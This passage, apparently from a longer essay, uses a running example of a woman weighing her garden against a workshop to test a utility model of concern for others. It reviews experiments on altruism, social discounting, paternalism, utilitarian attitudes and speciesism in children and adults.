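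The general formula answers part of this objection because it keeps U separate from Mira's own interest. When others count at full weight, she keeps the garden and gives up a personal benefit of 1.0. Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", and λ measures how far the two can differ. He is criticising economists who treat the number a person maximises as her welfare.

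Commitment to a rule is harder to represent with the formula. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes a guest who politely declines the last apple on the table but would have taken one if there had been two. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on whether there is a second apple, which violates the usual requirement that choices be consistent, though nobody would think her irrational.

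*A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia, 2024) gives a similar example about people who ask themselves "What if everyone did this?" Two players each choose left, middle or right. Each wins £1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise they get nothing. Someone who asks this question always chooses left, because it is the only choice that wins money when both players make it.

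If a player expects the other player to choose left or middle with equal probability, left gives her an even chance of £1, while middle gives her nothing. She chooses left, so she appears to prefer the chance of £1. If she instead expects middle or right with equal probability, left gives her nothing, while middle and right each give her an even chance of £1. She still chooses left, so she now appears to prefer getting nothing, and no ranking of the amounts of money fits both choices.

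Salonia restores a utility function by including in each outcome what would have happened if everyone had acted the same way. Under certain conditions, the player's utility is then the value of the actual result plus the value of the hypothetical one. Mira could include the hypothetical value in V. She might keep her trees because the district would be bare if everyone built on their gardens, even though building on hers alone would make little difference. Salonia argues that money can't compensate such a person for being unable to act on her principle, although it could if she cared only about material results. Her principle differs from an ordinary taste in this respect.

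The obvious reply to Sen's more radical claim, that committed people don't always pursue their own goals, is that Mira can't pursue the neighbour's goal without making it her own. The *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) defends Sen by pointing to shared goals, which do not reduce to the goals of individuals. Two people playing a duet, for example, are pursuing something together that neither could fully describe as a private aim. This defence works for a duet but hardly for Mira and the stranger, who have no joint project. She can accept that every goal she acts on is hers in the sense that it moves her, without accepting that the goal is about her. A utility function requires only that the goal move her.

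### Whether any behaviour would fit

The solutions to the apple and game examples bring back the worry that almost any choices fit some utility function if we describe the outcomes finely enough. For instance, the polite guest's choices become consistent once we treat "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as different outcomes.

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) notes that Joseph Butler had already argued in the 1720s against the idea that whatever a person does must further her own interests. If an economist defines a person's utility by her preferences and her preferences by her choices, anyone who chooses consistently appears to maximise her own utility, even a class-conscious militant. Sen calls this a "remarkably mute theory" because it explains behaviour by preferences that it defines by that same behaviour.

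The theory has some content because it rules out inconsistent choices, but Sen notes that inconsistency is hard to establish. Someone who eats fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday may like variety, and someone who stops eating lamb may have changed her tastes. He guessed that, if polled, some economists would call the theory impossible to refute, some would call it refutable but so far unrefuted, and some would call it plainly false.

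Salonia shows how to widen the description of outcomes without making it trivial. If we included the chosen act itself, any choice would fit. If we include only the actual results and what would happen if everyone did the same, we can still test the description, because a person must be indifferent between two acts that match in both respects. If she keeps preferring one of them, the description is wrong. Mira can test her own V in the same way if she lists the few things it may depend on, such as trees, promises and what would happen if everyone built, before looking at her choices.

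Evidence other than choices can also help. Sen thought that we cannot learn how important commitment is from choices alone, and that we also need introspection and discussion. If Mira keeps the garden, she can say whether she did it for the hens or because she had promised. Her answer may be mistaken or dishonest, but her later choices can contradict it, whereas an explanation invented after those choices would always fit them.

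Fixed weights also let the formula predict Mira's choices. Suppose her own interest has weight 1 and she builds the workshop, gaining 1.0 while the others lose 1.1. If none of her other values (V) is at stake, her weight on the others' preferences, λ, must be below 0.91. She then turns down a second project that would bring her 1.0 and cost the others 2.0, so λ must be above 0.5. The formula then predicts that she will accept a third project that brings her 1.0 and costs the others 0.9, and refuse a fourth that brings her 1.0 and costs them 2.5. If she accepts the fourth, and nothing on her list of other values distinguishes it from the second, the formula does not describe how she chooses.

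## Checking the model against what people choose and judge

Mira's answers to two offers were enough to predict her answers to two more. Experimenters can look for the same regularity in real people. If the model is right, people who give money away should respond consistently when the price of giving changes. They should give up something for people they hardly know, though less than for friends. They should usually give others what those others want, unless one of a short list of other values is at stake. The weight they put on a stranger or an animal should also stay about the same from one decision to the next.

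Choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A would count against the model, because no utility function fits those choices. So would generosity that disappears whenever nobody is watching, or help that ignores what the recipients want when the helper couldn't have given a reason in advance. A complete test would follow the same people through all of these decisions. Economists and psychologists have mostly tested one part of the model at a time, on different people, so their results can count against that part but can't show that any one person fits the whole model.

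### Giving when the price changes

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. Each token was worth one to four points, often more to one student than to the other, and each point was worth ten cents. Each student made at least eight such decisions, and the experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid out the money.

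Suppose a student has 40 tokens, which she can keep or pass to another student. In one decision, a token is worth 1 point to her if she keeps it and 3 points to the other student if she passes it on. In another, it is worth 3 points to her or 1 to the other student. Each cell gives her points, then the other student's.

| What she wants | Giving is cheap | Giving is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible for herself | 40, 0 | 120, 0 |
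| Equal payoffs | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| The largest total | 0, 120 | 120, 0 |

She can mix these motives and still be consistent. But suppose she keeps 36 tokens when passed tokens are worth more points than kept ones, so she gets 36 points and the other student gets 12. Suppose she also passes on 36 tokens when kept tokens are worth more, so she gets 12 points and the other student gets 36. In each decision, she could have had the outcome she chose in the other, with 16 tokens left over. If she would always rather have more points for herself, no utility function fits both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such patterns, including those that run through a chain of several choices.

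Eighteen students violated GARP. For 14 of them, a tiny change in choices would have removed the violation, and only three were inconsistent by more than a small margin. The test was hard to pass by accident. When Andreoni and Miller had a computer divide the tokens at random, it violated the axioms 78 per cent of the time with eight decisions, and 95 per cent of the time with the eleven that some students faced. They also created artificial students by drawing each choice at random from those the real students had made, and 76 per cent of these artificial students failed with eight decisions. The real students were therefore consistent as individuals, though they differed greatly from each other.

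Forty students kept everything every time, 25 always made the payoffs equal, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. The other 100 came fairly close to one of these patterns. A fixed weight on the other student's money explains only some of these choices. If λ is 0.5 and every point matters equally, a student passes on all her tokens when they are worth more than twice as much to the other student, and otherwise keeps them all. The 25 who equalised payoffs never kept or passed on all their tokens. They fit the model only if V includes a concern for equality, or if extra points lose importance extremely fast as a person gets more.

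For the 100 students who fitted no pattern exactly, Andreoni and Miller estimated a more flexible function:

U = [a × ownᵖ + (1 − a) × otherᵖ]^(1/p)

Here a is the weight on the student's own payoff, and p determines how quickly extra points lose importance. The function ranks the options the same way as a × ownᵖ/p + (1 − a) × otherᵖ/p, a weighted sum of two utilities like the first two parts of Mira's formula. The estimates imply that the weight on the other student's payoff relative to her own, (1 − a)/a, is about 0.32 for students close to the selfish pattern, 0.53 for those close to equal payoffs and 0.74 for those close to the largest total. These figures assume that points matter to both students in the same way, a choice of scale that no pattern of giving could confirm.

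The estimated functions also roughly fit an earlier experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. They predicted that players would cooperate between 6 and 22 per cent of the time, and players did so about 20 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the weights apply across situations, although the players were different people.

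However, people give less when their anonymity is better protected. When a token was worth the same to both students, they gave away 23 per cent on average. Andreoni and Miller mention two experiments with a stricter "double-blind" procedure, in which people gave only 9 and 15 per cent. Some of the apparent concern for others may therefore be concern for one's reputation, which belongs with self-interest.

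A few students put a negative weight on the other person's gains, at least when they had the smaller share. In an extra task, 34 students had fixed shares of a pool of 100 to 140 tokens and decided how much each token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. A student with 10 tokens could earn $1 while the other earned $13, or set a lower value and reduce both amounts. Eight students set a lower value at least once. They did so about four times as often with the smaller share as with the larger one, so a general dislike of inequality doesn't explain their choices well. The choices of four of the eight still fitted a reasonably well-behaved utility function. Kaneko and Nzitat's ethical rankings, which allow negative weights, could describe these four students, but a model that assumes goodwill could not.

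### Friends, acquaintances and strangers

Edgeworth's suggestion that another person's happiness counts for a fraction that shrinks with social distance is also open to measurement. In *Social Discounting* (2006), the psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked how much money people would forgo to give $75 to somebody else. Participants imagined a list of people they knew, starting with the person closest to them. The amount they would forgo fell with the recipient's place on the list, N, along a curve called a hyperbola:

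v = 75 / (1 + kN)

The constant k measures how steeply a person's generosity declines. If money matters equally to giver and recipient, v/75 is the weight the giver puts on the recipient relative to herself. For someone with a k of 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the formula gives:

| Place on the list | Amount forgone | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.43 | 0.95 |
| 10 | $50.00 | 0.67 |
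| 20 | $37.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | $12.50 | 0.17 |

The shape of the curve matters for people near the end of the list. On the hyperbola, most of the decline happens among friends and relatives, and concern for distant acquaintances levels off well above zero. If concern instead fell by the same proportion with every step, and still reached $50 at the tenth place, it would be down to $1.30 at the hundredth. Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Social discounting and delay discounting*, used the same kind of measure and also found a hyperbola.

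A single λ for everyone therefore describes people badly, but separate coefficients are hard to interpret. Someone may give up more for her sister because she expects to share in the benefit, or less for a rich friend because the friend doesn't need the money.

The rewards used in experiments are a further problem. Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011) point out in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* that real laboratory rewards are typically smaller than those in everyday life, and that large ones are almost always hypothetical. When the reward is hypothetical, participants can say they would give up $50 for a friend without losing any money.

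### Giving people what they want

Someone can be generous and still ignore what the recipient prefers, so generosity alone does not justify a preference term. Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, invited people to donate to a smoker with diabetes. The patient was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the shop price. One group could give money and another could give patches, and the average donation was 40 per cent larger in the second group. When people could give either, more than 90 per cent of donations took the form of patches.

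Suppose the patches cost £30 and the patient would pay at most £10 for them. He would then much rather have £30 in cash. If a donor has weight λ on his preferences and measures them by what he would pay, cash scores 30λ and patches score 10λ. She sends patches only if she puts some further value on his health, h, and:

10λ + h > 30λ, so h > 20λ

Most donors apparently did value his health in this way. A defender of the preference term can reply that the patient may be like Jack, who wanted to quit and went on smoking. If his informed preference is for patches, the donors were helping him to get what he really wanted. But it is harder to explain in this way why Jacobsson and colleagues got similar results in further experiments, including one that replaced the patches with exercise. Some people who don't exercise are no doubt failing to do what they want, but others would rather do something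 else.

Limiting people's options is a more direct way to override their preferences. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had 303 people in Cologne decide which payments a later participant could choose from. On one menu the options were €15 in six months, €2 now with €12 in six months, and €4 now with €2 in six months. The deciders could remove options as long as one remained, or leave an option available and advise against it. Their own earnings did not depend on what they removed. Because the later participants ranked all three options before learning which were available, removing one could not spare them from having to resist temptation.

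In about a third of decisions, people removed the option with the most money now. They removed the middle option 12 per cent of the time and the most patient one 5 per cent of the time. About 38 per cent of the deciders never removed anything. One of them explained that, despite having a strong opinion, they would not dictate anyone's choice. Most of the restrictions were well meant, since in 65 per cent of cases people said the smaller menu was better for the other participant. In 26 per cent they said it was worse.

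The deciders also gave some weight to what the others wanted. Some participants described themselves as impatient and happy about it, and others as impatient but often sorry afterwards. On average, deciders let the second group take €0.31 less immediately than the first. A concern for informed preferences would predict this, since people who regret their impatience seem to want help with it.

Other results fit that explanation less well. Many economists think people overvalue money they can have immediately, and delaying both payments by a week should weaken this temptation. The deciders expected others to choose more patiently after such a delay, and chose more patiently themselves, but they did not restrict the menus any less. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. Those who were more patient in their own choices also imposed more patience on others. Ambuehl and colleagues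 found the same pattern in opinions about real policies. People who drank less were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another country.

The deciders also tended to assume that other people's choices would resemble their own. Patient deciders imposed stricter limits than impatient ones, yet both groups expected their limits to affect about the same number of people. Anyone who uses Hare's method could make the same mistake. When Mira imagines herself in the neighbour's situation, she may be finding out what she would want there rather than what the neighbour wants.

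These experiments count against the idea that concern for others is only concern for their preferences. People seem to combine some respect for what others want with their own view of what is good for them, and the formula can represent that view only by putting it in V. That is acceptable if the view is stable, so that someone who values patience should restrict impatient choices in similar ways each time. The restrictions people imposed in the experiment predicted their support for real paternalistic policies, which is some evidence that such views carry over to other decisions. But including other people's patience in V is very different from respecting preference autonomy. Harsanyi would regard much of it as an imposition, at least where the impatient person knows the facts and is content.

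### Impartiality and harm

Preference utilitarians care equally about everyone, and they also accept harming one person when this satisfies others' preferences more. A person could do the first without the second. Kahane, Everett and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two separately (*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, 2017). They began with 94 statements and showed them to eleven moral philosophers, including Singer, Kagan and Broome. They then tested 77 statements on 960 people, most of whom had some college education, and kept nine. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

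Five of the statements concern impartial beneficence. One is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure, since we need only one. Another is that we should care equally about all human beings and not favour those close to us. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds.

In a second sample of 282 people, the correlation between scores for impartial beneficence and instrumental harm was only 0.14, which means that one score accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. Fifty people scored above the middle of the scale on both, 118 on neither, 67 only on impartial beneficence and 47 only on instrumental harm. More empathic people tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. The two attitudes did go together in a sample of moral philosophers,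 and Kahane, Everett and colleagues report in *The Disunity of Utilitarian Psychology* that Singer got a predictably high score.

For most people, then, how much they care about strangers is a poor predictor of whether they would harm someone for the greater good. Mira's formula represents impartial concern as a high λ for everyone, and a refusal to harm as part of V or as a constraint. These extra parts help describe the 67 people who were impartial but opposed to harm, which would be hard to do with a preference term alone.

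The scale measures what people agree with, which may differ from what they do. Kahane and colleagues checked it against other judgements, including dilemmas in which someone can put the greater good ahead of self, family or country. Impartial beneficence correlated at 0.50 with approving of this, but these were still judgements rather than actions. They also report that the median charitable donation in Britain is £168 a year, while the median salary is about £27,000, and that the four most popular causes do not focus on the developing world. Ten per cent of that salary would be about sixteen times the median donation. The statements are also about wellbeing and need rather than preferences, so somebody could agree with all of them and still send the smoker patches.

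### Humans and other animals

The larger disagreement about Mira's garden is over the dog and the hens. Ordinary comparisons between humans and animals don't show why people favour humans, because the two differ in both species and mental abilities. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) used imaginary cases to separate these factors. In one experiment, 250 Americans read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans with the same abilities and capacity for pain, then said which of two patients should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine. In another, 253 people considered chimpanzees and humans with abilities ranging from an animal's level to well above an ordinary human's. In a third, 559 people said whom to help when the chimpanzees were replaced with monkeys or an invented extraterrestrial species.

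| Choice | Human first | No preference | Non-human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or chimpanzee, both with lower abilities | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| Impaired human or more able chimpanzee | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Human or more able chimpanzee, including above-human abilities | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| Human or extraterrestrial from an intelligent species | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Human or monkey | 85% | 8% | 6% |

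The last three rows average several comparisons. Mental ability had some influence, since support for the human fell as the chimpanzee's abilities rose. But even when the chimpanzee was more able, more people favoured the human than favoured the chimpanzee. People also cared more about ability in animals than in humans. In the first experiment, 48 per cent preferred the more able of two chimpanzees, but only 32 per cent preferred the more able of two humans.

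These answers are evidence against Kagan's suggestion that most people base moral status on being a person or having been able to be one. A chimpanzee that reasons as well as a human is a person in that sense, yet most participants still chose the human. The typical nature of a species also made little difference, since participants treated the extraterrestrials much the same whether or not most of their species were intelligent. Williams's idea of loyalty to one's own species fits many of the answers better. In later experiments, many participants thought that members of any species should put their own kind first, although some thought humans were more valuable regardless of who was choosing.

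All of these participants were Americans recruited online, and the cases were far from everyday life. Some participants may not have believed that a chimpanzee could be exactly as able as a human. Caviola and colleagues tried to account for this in the first experiment by excluding anyone who rated the chimpanzees' abilities below those of the matching humans.

### Children and adults

People seem to favour humans over animals more strongly as they grow from childhood to adulthood. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) told children aged five to nine, and a group of adults, that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one. The boats carried between one and a hundred humans, dogs or pigs. In the first study, with 207 children and 222 adults, 71 per cent of the children saved a hundred dogs over one human. Many children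 valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most chose ten pigs over one human. Most adults saved one human even over a hundred animals. People might save one boat while thinking it right to save the other, so in a second study the researchers asked what a man who always does the right thing would do. The difference between children and adults remained.

We can convert these answers into rough moral weights. Someone who saves one human over a hundred dogs gives each dog a weight below 0.01, if a dog loses as much by dying as a human does. If the dog loses only a tenth as much, the weight is below 0.1. A child who saves ten pigs over one human gives each pig a weight above 0.1 if the pig loses as much as the human, and above 1 if it loses a tenth as much. Mira would build if her dog and hens had a weight of 0.01, because that is far below the 0.17 at which her decision changes.

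The conversion assumes that people add up the animals' losses. An adult who would save one human over any number of dogs has no exchange rate between humans and dogs, so we would need a priority rule to describe that choice. People who would readily weigh a hen's comfort against their own convenience may also follow such a rule when choosing who lives.

*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether children care less than adults do about species, or only about intelligence. The study used a story in which magical snow had made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all of them could feel pain and emotions equally. In the United States, 58 children and 64 adults chose whom to save from sinking boats, and 94 children and 91 adults did the same in Spain. In both countries, children favoured humans less than adults did, however clever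 the human and the monkey were. The American adults also preferred the cleverer of two humans and the cleverer of two monkeys, while the American children showed no clear preference in either case.

So children appear to give less weight to species itself, and may also give less weight to intelligence. Caviola and colleagues add that studies with Polish participants also found that children value animals more than adults do. The pattern may not hold everywhere. An article from the psychology association APS quotes Wilks's suggestion that strong speciesism might be less widespread where vegetarianism is much more common.

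### Intelligence, suffering or similarity

Species membership is the best single predictor in these experiments, and intelligence comes second. The capacity to suffer is harder to rank because the researchers usually held it equal. The experiments therefore show that people favour humans even when told that an animal would suffer as much, but not how much people would respond to a difference in suffering. In *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) found that people valued some species less than others even after the researchers accounted for people's own beliefs about how intelligent and how capable of feeling the animals were.

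Beliefs about suffering may also partly result from how people treat animals. According to Caviola and colleagues, earlier research found that people are more inclined to deny the capacity to suffer in animals they classify as food than in pets. If eating pigs makes people think pigs feel less, a link between perceived suffering and moral weight doesn't show that perceived suffering determines the weight.

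How well similarity to humans matches people's judgments depends on what similarity means. Wilks and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, which found that people feel less empathy and compassion for creatures more distantly related to humans. This fits Mira's likely attitude to her neighbour, her dog and a beetle. But a distant relative usually also looks less like us and seems less intelligent, so we can't tell from this finding which of these matters. Empathy is also different from moral weight, since someone may feel little for an octopus and still think it wrong to hurt one.

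Two comparisons suggest that relatedness is not the whole explanation. Children valued pigs less than dogs, although the two are equally distant relatives of humans and have similar intelligence. People were also less inclined to put a human ahead of an extraterrestrial than ahead of a monkey, even though an extraterrestrial would not be related to us at all, and even when the extraterrestrials came from a species of low intelligence. People seem to respond both to how much a creature resembles them and to what they associate with its kind, including whether they keep it as a pet or eat it.

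### Describing standards without justifying them

These results describe people's standards but don't show whether those standards are right. Mira could use the results to predict what her neighbours will think of her workshop, but not to settle how much her hens should count.

Findings about where a judgement comes from might seem to do more. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, consider whether they could debunk common intuitions about animals. Such an argument might run as follows:

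1. People give humans priority largely because of species membership.
2. Species membership is morally irrelevant.
3. So the fact that people give humans priority is little reason to think they are right to do so.

The experiments support the first step, and the conclusion is reasonable if the second step is true. But no experiment could establish the second step. Singer and Williams could both accept every percentage in the table and still disagree about that step, which Singer accepts and Williams rejects.

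The difference between children and adults doesn't settle the question either. Someone might say that children see animals clearly until adults teach them to value humans more, since a society that eats animals has an interest in teaching this. Someone else might say that children do not yet understand what a human life contains. People learn some prejudices as they grow up, but they also learn to keep promises and care about strangers, so the age at which an attitude appears is poor evidence for or against it.

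The experiments are more useful against arguments that rely on claims about what people believe. A philosopher who defends typical natures by saying they explain our ordinary convictions has to account for the participants who treated intelligent and unintelligent extraterrestrial species alike. He can still defend the view on other grounds, but he would then be asking people to change their standards.
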